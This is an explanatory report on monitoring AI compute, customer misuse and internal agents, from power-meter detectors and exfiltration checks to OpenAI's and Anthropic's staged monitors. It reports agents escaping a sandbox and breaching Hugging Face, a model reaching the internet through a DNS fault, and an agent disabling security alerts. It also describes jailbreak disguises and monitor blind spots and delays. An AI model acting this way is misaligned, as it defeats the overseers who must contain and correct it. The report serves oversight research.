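A classifier that detects AI training needs examples of it. Kimpson's study of a single GPU avoided this need by checking whether the GPU was doing the work its operator had declared, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The detector learned what the electric current looked like during those three activities and flagged any five-second window that looked different. It raised an alarm when it had flagged three out of five consecutive, overlapping windows.

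On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes of five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The detector found all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. There were no false alarms in the remaining half-hour of text generation, but that is too short a period to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each with its own detector, would have about 27,000 false alarms a day.

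An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a program that ran training computations but discarded every update, so it trained no model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

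The detector also depended on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson left out prompt processing, the detector flagged all of it, a mistake that an inspector would soon notice. A more dangerous fault arose when the detector had learned only from text generation but idle periods were also used to set the alarm threshold. These periods scored as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The detector then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have thought it was working perfectly. Kimpson exposed the fault by running known training, of which the faulty detector flagged 0.17% and the working one 100%. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence unless somebody regularly tests the monitor with activity it should catch.

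The table applies the published error rates to two possible base rates of undeclared training, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 observed periods.

| Detector | Length of each period | Training detected | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 100 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 30 seconds | 98.9% | 3.06% | 25% | 3% |
| Current probe on one GPU (Kimpson) | 5 seconds | 99.9% | 0.6% | 63% | 14% |
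| Simulated facility meter, one window (Kimpson and colleagues) | 5 minutes | 96% | 1% | 49% | 9% |
| Simulated facility meter, disguised training (Kimpson and colleagues) | 24 hours | 87% | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

The facility meter has the highest precision over a full day because each decision draws on much more evidence. The figures for the current probe assume that everything except the hidden training is declared. An undeclared weather simulation would also trigger the probe and lower its precision.

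None of the four studies involved an operator who was hiding a real training run. The researchers wrote both the honest and the disguised programs. Kimpson's test used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Frontier training uses many GPUs across many machines, and only the facility study considers that scale, in simulation.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve a model's results by using more computation at inference, and that fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, is becoming more powerful. A regulator could then correctly classify a facility's work as inference and still know little about how dangerous that work was.

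### Smuggled data in a model's outputs

Someone who controls a company's servers could try to steal a model's weights by hiding pieces of them in the model's ordinary responses. A firewall wouldn't flag this traffic, because the server is supposed to send responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the responses by regenerating them on a separate, trusted server.

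A language model normally chooses each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. A starting value, the seed, determines the sequence of random numbers used for these choices. With the same model, prompt and seed, the second server can calculate how likely each token in the response was. An unaltered response should closely match what the second server calculates, apart from small numerical differences between machines. If somebody has altered the response to carry data, it should contain tokens that the seed would probably not have produced.

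The researchers tested this on four openly available models. For one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the responses, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day. A mismatch shows that the server did not produce the response in the expected way. Someone still has to find the cause, because the check also flags software faults and a mismatch alone doesn't prove theft.

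At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a million checks produce about 100 false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a running score, like the one for the facility meter, to keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit even if the check runs after every response. On all four models tested, the method quickly detected staged leaks by a sender who lacked information about the server's random choices. Results for a better-informed sender varied, and some very slow leaks remained undetected after 250 responses. Leaking that slowly could delay the theft of a whole model but might still be enough to steal a small secret such as a password.

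This check is far more intrusive than a power meter because whoever runs it needs the prompts, the responses and the model's weights. A developer can run it on its own servers, but an outside inspector would need access to customers' text and to the weights, which are the developer's main trade secret.

### Patterns across sessions and accounts

A provider can also use the combination of requests a customer makes as evidence. Suppose 2% of innocent accounts ask for help scanning a network, 2% ask for a script that tries out passwords, and 2% ask for help sorting a large file of personal records. None of these requests alone is strong evidence of an attack. But if they were independent, only 8 in a million innocent accounts would make all three. If half of attackers' accounts did so, the combination would have a likelihood ratio of 62,500. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker,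 an account that made all three requests would have an 86% chance of being an attacker's.

But the requests are not independent. Companies hire security testers to attack their own systems, and a tester might make all three requests. If one account in 2,000 belongs to such a tester, the probability falls to about 9%. To tell testers from attackers, the provider needs other information, such as who the targets are and whether they agreed to the test.

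The number and variety of targets can help show whether activity is innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic traced one of them to two people it described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, who ran "agent swarms" against roughly fifty organisations. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that the targets were government and company networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and that the attackers obtained citizens' data from one government agency. A single request to examine a server could come from a contractor working for its owner, but an innocent explanation is much harder to find when two students examine the networks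 of dozens of unrelated organisations in three regions.

Fifty is the number of targets, however, which can be much larger than the number of successful break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

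Stolen credentials make it harder to say who is responsible. According to unwire.hk, another case in the September 2026 report involved a Russian-speaking operator who used stolen API keys, the codes that link a program's requests to a particular customer. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the provider to come from that customer, so the provider could correctly detect an attack and still blame the person whose key was stolen. A sudden change in an account's behaviour may mean that a key has been stolen, but the customer may also have started a new project. The provider can easily find out by asking the customer, and can stop the misuse without penalising anyone by replacing the key.

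In other cases, the evidence is spread over so many accounts that each one looks ordinary. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, and presenting the answers as its own. According to unwire.hk, almost 300,000 requests passed through 5,380 fake accounts in ten days. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which would be unremarkable for a real customer. Only comparing accounts could reveal the scale. China's foreign ministry has rejected similar accusations by United States agencies as groundless.

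Linking accounts also causes errors. Thousands of students may share one university's internet address, and many unrelated customers may copy the same prompt from a public website. A provider that compares every account with every other will also find many coincidences, as in the search of hotel records for conspirators. A wrong link can lead the provider to attribute one person's attack to a whole group.

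A single customer's conversations can also be informative only when read together. unwire.hk describes a unit in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance and flight-control software for rockets and missiles. The unit split the work across separate conversations so that no single prompt revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests and let others through. The unit test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that it had built a working weapon.

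Unlike the traffic and hardware studies, these cases involved real activity, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The cases can show that monitoring sometimes works, but not how many innocent accounts Anthropic investigated or how many attackers it missed. The findings also rest on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check. And they did not come from outside signals alone, since Anthropic could hardly have known that the unit in Yemen was writing missile software without seeing the content of its requests.

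The report includes five cases of possible help with biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic could not determine, even from the content, whether they intended any harm. One case, according to unwire.hk, was a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to give the chikungunya virus new abilities.

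## How strong must suspicion be before anyone looks deeper?

When a monitor flags a session, the provider has to decide whether to look at it more closely. The simplest rule compares the expected benefit of looking with the cost. Let p be the probability that the session is prohibited, B the harm the provider would avert by finding the violation, and C the cost of looking, which includes staff time and the intrusion on the customer. The provider pays C every time it looks but averts B only if there is a violation to find, so the average benefit is p × B. It should look when

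> p × B > C, or equivalently p > C/B

The threshold C/B is low when the suspected harm is great and high when the inspection is intrusive. Doctors reason similarly. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung.

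Suppose finding a violation in the million-session example prevents 1,000 points of harm. The scale is arbitrary because only the ratio of C to B matters. The table applies the rule using the probabilities calculated earlier, which were 0.9% after the first flag and 31% after both signals.

| Next step | Cost (C) | Threshold (C/B) | Probability so far | Should the provider do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
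| Run an automated second check | 5 | 0.5% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Have a person read the transcript | 100 | 10% | 31% | Yes, but not after the first flag alone |
| Open the customer's whole archive | 500 | 50% | 31% | No |

The answers change with the base rate, which the provider may not know. If one session in 1,000 were prohibited, a session with both signals would have an 82% chance of being prohibited, and the provider could open the archive. If only one in 100,000 were prohibited, a flagged session would have a 0.09% chance, too low even for the automated check.

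The rule also assumes that looking will find every violation, but the automated check finds only half. Checking all 10,089 flagged sessions would cost 50,445 points, and reading the 145 transcripts that show both signals would cost another 14,500. The provider would find 45 violations and avert harm worth 45,000 points, for a net loss of about 20,000. It would break even if each check cost about 3 points instead of 5, or if B were about 1,440. A step that passes the rule on its own can therefore fail once the provider counts missed violations and the cost of later steps.

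### Who bears the cost

Some people would not count a violator's loss of privacy as a harm. If only intrusions on innocent customers count, the provider should look when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, so the odds of a violation, rather than its probability, must exceed C/B. The medical model in *The threshold model revisited* has the same form, comparing the expected benefit of treating a sick patient with the expected harm of treating a healthy one.

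*Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. A risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the monitoring example, counting only the innocent would lower the threshold for opening the archive from 50% to 33%, still just above the 31% that the two signals provide.

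The patient, however, is weighing two harms to himself. In monitoring, the provider chooses the threshold, the customer is the one intruded on, and most of the benefit may go to other people. A provider therefore has reason to underestimate C, which gives customers reason to want someone else to check the estimate.

### Milder steps, pauses and time limits

B should include only the harm that the next step would avert and a milder step could not. Suppose a reviewer reads the transcript and confirms the violation. The probability is now close to 100%, well above the threshold for opening the archive. But if suspending the account averts 900 of the 1,000 points of harm, opening the archive can avert at most another 100 and would itself do 500 points of harm, so it isn't worth opening even though the violation is nearly certain. The answer would be different if the archive might identify victims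 who needed a warning.

This is the main argument for a duty to try milder means first. If asking customers for an explanation cleared up 80 of the 100 false cases, reviewers would read 65 transcripts instead of 145. But a violator can lie or use the warning to destroy evidence, so the duty makes most sense when the provider can check the answer and a short delay is safe.

Doctors also distinguish between looking further and acting. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds for how likely a disease is. Below the lower one, the disease is too unlikely to be worth testing for, and above the upper one, the doctor can start treatment without another test. Testing is useful between the two, where the result could change the decision. By the same reasoning, reading more of a customer's work is pointless if the provider would take the same action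 whatever it found. But the provider still needs enough evidence to support a sanction, because a suspended customer can dispute the decision.

Pausing an agent can prevent harm without exposing anyone's records. Suppose a pause loses 20 points of work a day and averts 900 of the 1,000 points of harm. A one-day pause is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2.2%, whereas reading the transcript requires 10%. Once the agent has stopped, reading its transcript can avert at most the remaining 100 points, which doesn't outweigh the downside of reading it.

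But somebody has to decide whether to restart the agent, and an innocent customer may prefer a quick review to a long interruption. After five days, the pause has harmed the customer as much as reading the transcript would have. A pause also can't retrieve data the agent has already sent. It works best as a short precaution that gives the customer time to explain the activity or agree to a review.

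The threshold rule can also set a time limit on closer monitoring. Suppose again that a signal appears on 30% of days for a violating account and 10% of days for an innocent one. If an account starts with a 31% probability of being in violation, six days in a row without the signal reduce that to about 9%. If the threshold for watching the account is the same as for reading a transcript, the provider should then stop. A fixed expiry date also helps because someone must make a new case for continuing.

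### When the possible harm is enormous

A very large B could justify opening every customer's archive without waiting for a signal. Suppose a provider fears that a customer will use its model to prepare a biological attack, and sets B at 10 million. If one session in 10,000 is prohibited, p × B for a randomly chosen session is 1,000, twice the cost of opening its owner's whole archive.

Part of the problem is that p, at one in 10,000, covers every kind of violation, while B describes only the worst kind. If one violation in 10,000 involves a biological attack, p is one in 100 million and the expected benefit is 0.1, too little to justify even an automated check. But a provider could reverse this result by choosing a larger B, and nobody can measure the harm of an attack that has not happened. Inspection may also do more harm as it spreads, because people who expect a provider to read everything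 may stop asking about their health, legal problems or politics.

Rights-based critics hold that an intrusion needs grounds specific to the person, however large the expected benefit. Suppose 2% of accounts in some profession break the rules. That exceeds the 0.5% threshold for an automated check, so the rule would allow the provider to check everyone in the profession, including people who have done nothing suspicious. People can usually avoid acting suspiciously, but they can't easily leave a profession because some of its other members break rules.

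A defender of the threshold rule can reply that individual suspicion is statistical too. A flag places a session in a group of which 0.9% are prohibited, less than the 2% for the profession. The critics' distinction therefore depends on where the probability comes from, so more accurate estimates would not settle the disagreement. The critics must accept that some preventable harm will occur because nobody had grounds to look, and the defender must accept intrusions on people who did nothing to invite them.

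The US Supreme Court combined the two approaches in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a case about a detective who frisked three men in the street. The court weighed the need for a search against the intrusion, but also required specific facts to support the search (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, wrote that the danger of concealed weapons could justify acting on less than a probability, though it might not justify routine checks of everyone. On this view, greater danger lowers the amount of suspicion required, but some is still needed.

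### Random audits

Random audits are hard to justify as a way of catching violators. In the million-session example, reading 1% of sessions at random would lose 1,000,000 points and find, on average, one violation, worth 1,000. Audits can still be useful because they can find violations that never trigger a flag, which gives the provider some idea of what its monitor misses. They also keep a reviewer's prejudice from affecting who is inspected, provided the selection is random.

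Audits may also deter people who know how to avoid the monitor's signals. If a harmful project takes 50 sessions and reviewers read 1% of all sessions, they have about a 40% chance of reading at least one from the project. Deterrence only works if people know about the audits and have something to lose, so it is weaker against someone using a stolen account. A reviewer who reads only one session may also fail to recognise a harmful task made up of innocent-looking steps.

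The case for audits is stronger when a developer is testing its own agents. If the tests provoke a violation in one run out of 100 and B is still 1,000, the expected benefit is 10 points per run, enough to justify an automated check of every run. If the records contain no users' material, C is almost entirely staff time and computation.

The balancing test in *Terry* came from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which the Supreme Court accepted housing inspections of whole areas without suspicion about any particular home. The Court required a warrant if the occupier refused, and reasonable standards for choosing the area. Similar limits could make random audits more acceptable to people who object to searches without suspicion. A provider could publish the audit rate, let a computer choose the sessions, and prevent reviewers from opening anything else.

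### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

American courts have spent decades deciding when police with incomplete information may look further. Their standards come from the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. The amendment does not generally restrict private companies, which must follow other laws and their contracts, but the cases contain well-tested reasoning about similar problems.

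In *Terry*, Cleveland detective Martin McFadden noticed two men taking turns to walk past the same shop window. They looked into it about 24 times, talking to each other after each trip, and a third man briefly joined them. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery. He stopped the three men, patted down their outer clothing and found guns on two of them. He did not search inside the third man's clothes because he felt nothing there that might be a weapon.

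The court upheld the search, reasoning that each act might have been innocent but that together they warranted investigation. The standard that emerged from the case, reasonable suspicion, requires less evidence than an arrest does, but the officer must be able to state specific facts. It also limits the search, so McFadden could look for weapons but could not search generally for evidence. A provider following the same principle could check a flagged session for stolen passwords without reading everything else the customer had written.

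An arrest or a search warrant normally requires probable cause, the higher standard. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court considered an anonymous letter that accused a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of selling drugs. The letter predicted that Sue would drive to Florida and that Lance would fly there a few days later and drive the car back, loaded with drugs. Police confirmed that Lance had flown to Florida, gone to a motel room registered in his wife's name and started driving north the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

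The court agreed that the letter alone would not have been enough, since nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how the writer knew these things. The police observations made up for this, even though flying to Florida and driving home are ordinary activities. The letter was also wrong on one point, that Sue would fly home. The case illustrates how innocent details can make a source more credible when the source predicted them. A monitor that predicted which server an agent would contact next would provide better evidence than one that noticed the contact afterwards.

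The court defined probable cause as a "fair probability" that a search will find evidence of a crime, and refused to reduce it to fixed rules. A summary in the Office of Justice Programs' *Illinois v. Gates What It Did and What It Did Not Do* concludes that the decision does little to help anyone looking for a precise standard. We therefore can't say whether a 31% probability would be enough. This flexibility lets judges consider facts that fixed rules might not cover, but it leaves designers of automated monitors without a numerical threshold.

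### How reliable must a detector be?

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered signals from a German shepherd named Aldo, who could indicate that he smelled drugs but not explain why. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a police officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate and saw that Harris was nervous. Aldo then signalled at the door handle. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo later signalled at the same truck again, and the officer found nothing of interest.

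Florida's highest court had ruled that the police must produce records of the dog's performance in the field, including its false alarms. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It considered controlled tests a better measure because the testers know where the drugs are. In the field, nobody discovers that a dog has missed drugs if no search follows, and an apparent false alarm may be a correct response to a lingering smell. If a dog has performed well in controlled tests and the defendant doesn't challenge them, a court should find probable cause. But the defendant may argue that the tests were too easy or that the officer prompted the dog.

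This reasoning applies only partly to AI monitors. Controlled tests can measure a monitor's detection and false-positive rates, but not how common the targeted activity is among the people being monitored. Without that base rate, a provider can't tell what share of the monitor's flags will be correct. The opinion doesn't discuss this problem, which matters less when an officer already has a reason to stop and suspect a particular driver. A provider that screens every session needs field records as well as controlled tests.

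The court also argued that police have a strong incentive to use accurate dogs, because false alarms waste officers' time. That incentive may be weaker when software can run the next check with almost no effort. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the case, stressed that research and national standards should establish the reliability of new investigative techniques. For AI monitors, such standards could require tests on realistic traffic and give accused customers access to the results.

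The court added that judges should not assess probable cause in hindsight. Whether an inspection was justified depends on the evidence available before it began, regardless of whether it found a violation. To apply this principle, a provider would have to record its reasons before opening a transcript.

### Does searching in stages solve the problem?

Police have also searched location records in stages to find suspects. In the Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), officers investigating a bank robbery obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google first supplied anonymous locations for an hour around the robbery. The officers narrowed the list and received two hours of anonymous movements for the remaining phones, including outside the area. They narrowed it again, and Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie, whom the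 government charged with the robbery.

This procedure kept most people's names from the police, but the court still held that obtaining even a short period of Chatrie's location data was a search. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant provided probable cause and was specific enough at each step. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Jackson would have ruled the search unconstitutional because no judge supervised the narrowing, which left Google and the police too much discretion.

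Making each search less intrusive can also encourage more searches. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. A provider that makes each inspection less intrusive should therefore consider how many it will carry out.

### The NSA's alert list

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a fixed standard of suspicion but failed to apply it to an automated monitor. Beginning in May 2006, a secret court allowed the agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact but not what people said. The NSA could search them for a number only if it had a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. This limit was one of the court's main reasons for allowing the collection, since nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating.

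The agency also had an alert list of phone numbers that interested its analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the incoming records and notified staff of any matches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) noted in its order of 2 March that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 11%, had met the standard as of 15 January 2009.

The system resembled a staged monitor. Software screened all the numbers, but the process allowed further analysis of the call records only for numbers that had met the standard. The court's rule covered all access to the records, and the government conceded that the automated comparisons had violated it. Someone applying the threshold rule might still argue that such a comparison is so minor that it needs hardly any suspicion. Some NSA staff had apparently believed the court's rule applied only to "archived" data, not to records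 that had just arrived. The court found that this interpretation "strains credulity", because it would have let the agency avoid the rule by deciding when to archive the data.

The court did not learn of the problem for more than two years because the NSA had described the list incorrectly. In August 2006, the agency reported that the foreign numbers on the list had all met the standard. It gave similar descriptions in later reports, and eventually admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. According to a memorandum the U.S. government (2009) submitted to the court, Justice Department lawyers discussed the list with the NSA at a briefing on 9 January 2009. The government notified the court six days later.

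Manual searches had also broken the rule. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign phone numbers that had not gone through the required review. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately, but two analysts later searched for another 280 numbers without the necessary determination. The court concluded that the safeguards had been violated so often that they had "never functioned effectively".

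The court also questioned the program's benefits. After nearly three years, the government pointed to 275 reports to the FBI and gave three examples of preliminary investigations they had led to. The court did not consider opening an investigation particularly significant in itself, and asked the government to explain how the results justified keeping so much information about Americans. In terms of the threshold rule, the court would no longer accept the agency's own estimate of B.

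The court let the NSA continue collecting the records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without case-by-case approval. The agency could search without prior approval if there was an imminent threat to someone's life. It then had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day, identify the number and explain the suspicion and the emergency.

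## How do AI companies' monitors escalate today?

OpenAI and Anthropic have described staged monitors in enough detail to follow a case from the first automated check to the response. Of the three best-documented systems, two are OpenAI's and monitor the company's own agents, and the third is Anthropic's and screens customers' conversations.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains the general method, which it calls offline monitoring. After an agent has acted, a separate AI model reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is concerning and how to respond.

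OpenAI's monitor sorts its alerts by severity. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals.

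A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one. If the monitor covered 20 million sessions, it raised a moderate alert in one session in 20,000. A monitor with the 1% false-positive rate used in earlier examples would have produced about 200,000 false alerts from the same sessions.

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. With none in 20 million sessions, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such alerts is below one in 6.7 million. But scheming could be more common than alerts, because the monitor may miss some cases. If it missed nine out of ten, the upper limit on the rate of scheming would be ten times as high.

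A monitor that reads transcripts after an agent has acted can't prevent the first harmful action. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system might eventually check actions before agents carry them out.

### The August 2026 system

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company had not turned on its misalignment monitors for that evaluation. It had focused monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, mainly employees' use of frontier models and the largest training runs.

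OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a broader system. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. It also covers all other tool use by Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

In the first stage, activation classifiers score every token as the model produces it. If they detect a possible problem, the system passes the case to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and more expensive to run than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

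OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system first detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, uncertainty alone is enough for a pause, which suits a developer interrupting its own run better than a provider suspending a customer.

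The two periods total an hour, and the first begins when the monitor notices the activity, which may be some time after the agent acted. An hour may be short enough to interrupt a long intrusion into another company's network, but it would be too long to stop an agent from copying a password file and sending it elsewhere.

### Why the internals come first

OpenAI's August system checks activations before transcripts, although access to activations is usually considered more intrusive. It does this mainly because checking activations takes less computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe only needs to multiply them by learned weights and add up the results. A language model that reviews a transcript has to process all of the text again.

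*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difference in computation using Google's Gemma models. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe therefore takes little enough computation that a developer can run it on everything.

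The reversed order is also less intrusive than it may sound, because the probe reduces thousands of internal numbers to a score and nobody has to read the user's words unless the case is escalated. Someone who could store and study all the activations would learn much more. How intrusive a stage is depends on what the system extracts and who sees it, as well as on the level of access.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers, though the figure varies considerably between kinds of work. If its probes use as little computation as those in the Gemma calculation, nearly all of the increase must come from the later stages. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not disclose how much of its total computation it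 monitors. If it monitored half, monitoring would add about 10% to its total inference computation.

### How the system had changed by October

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers. The table is based on the accounts in Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
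|---|---|---|
| 0: Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, along with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2: Investigative agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code in an isolated environment | A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, and an alignment investigator for behaviour worth studying |
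| 3: Automated investigation | For sensitive work, the transcript alongside network logs and other records | The system decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI's system starts with the agent's behaviour and uses network logs last, to check what happened. For example, the logs can help show whether an agent's attempt to reach an outside server succeeded. By contrast, Alibaba's team started with a firewall alert, which led them to the agent's transcripts.

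Frontier reinforcement learning runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the model-based reviewer, so the first check is again on the transcript. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes miss too much or flag too much. Either way, OpenAI is willing to spend more on the first check for this work.

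The reviewer checks these two kinds of activity when the agent finishes a turn and when the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. Agents can take many actions in one turn, so a check at the end may come late. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes.

At OpenAI, the highest-priority alerts generally reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour because, according to Diario TI, there are too many false alarms to keep pages on around the clock for all activity. For most other activity, OpenAI pages people only during working hours, so an alert late on a Friday could wait until Monday even if the automated stages worked quickly. OpenAI has switched pages off for internal Codex use.

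The 30-minute pause also depended on people. The Next Web wrote in August that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time, but OpenAI had said only that it expected staff to pause the run. In October, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

An agent can also interfere with the alerts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts.

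### Two tests of the system's speed

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point, so staff would have had plenty of time to stop them.

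This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the system because of this incident, so it knew what kind of behaviour the monitors would face.

A case from September is better evidence because the outcome was not known in advance. A model in training used a fault in the DNS settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. But one fast detection doesn't establish a detection rate, and OpenAI's staff had misread other alerts about DNS as failed escape attempts.

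### Stopping an agent

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November to carry out decisions by staff or a monitor to stop an agent. Each research job receives an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, which then refuses the job's further requests.

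The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order because the software briefly stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay. But detecting the activity and deciding what to do can take much longer, so faster alerts and decisions would save more time.

Control Room doesn't rely on the code of individual research jobs, which researchers change often. If Control Room fails, the software denies every request. This interrupts research, but a system that allowed requests by default would leave agents running with no way to stop them.

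OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the stated coverage to all internal deployments that use tools. It also says that OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. If that isolation works, an agent can do less damage in the minutes before anyone stops it. During training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it has less evidence about how the model will behave.

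OpenAI also uses a version of the monitor when customers use tools with models that exceed the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. According to Diario TI, this version doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It can pause the conversation, and business customers can receive alerts.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic have a system meant to stop customers from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

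An earlier version used one classifier to check the customer's prompt and another to check the model's response. Neither checked the whole exchange, and attackers exploited this. They could hide a question in fragments across a long block of code, or have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The response then looked harmless when checked without the prompt.

These disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

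The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt. It was harder to fool than the earlier pair but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they split the work into two stages. In the final version, a probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier.

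One odd word could push the probe's score up, so the researchers trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens. A harmful exchange may also begin with many harmless words. To keep the probe from learning to treat those words as suspicious, the researchers gave most weight to the passages it scored as most likely to be harmful.

The second stage doesn't discard the probe's opinion. It combines the two scores:

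> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

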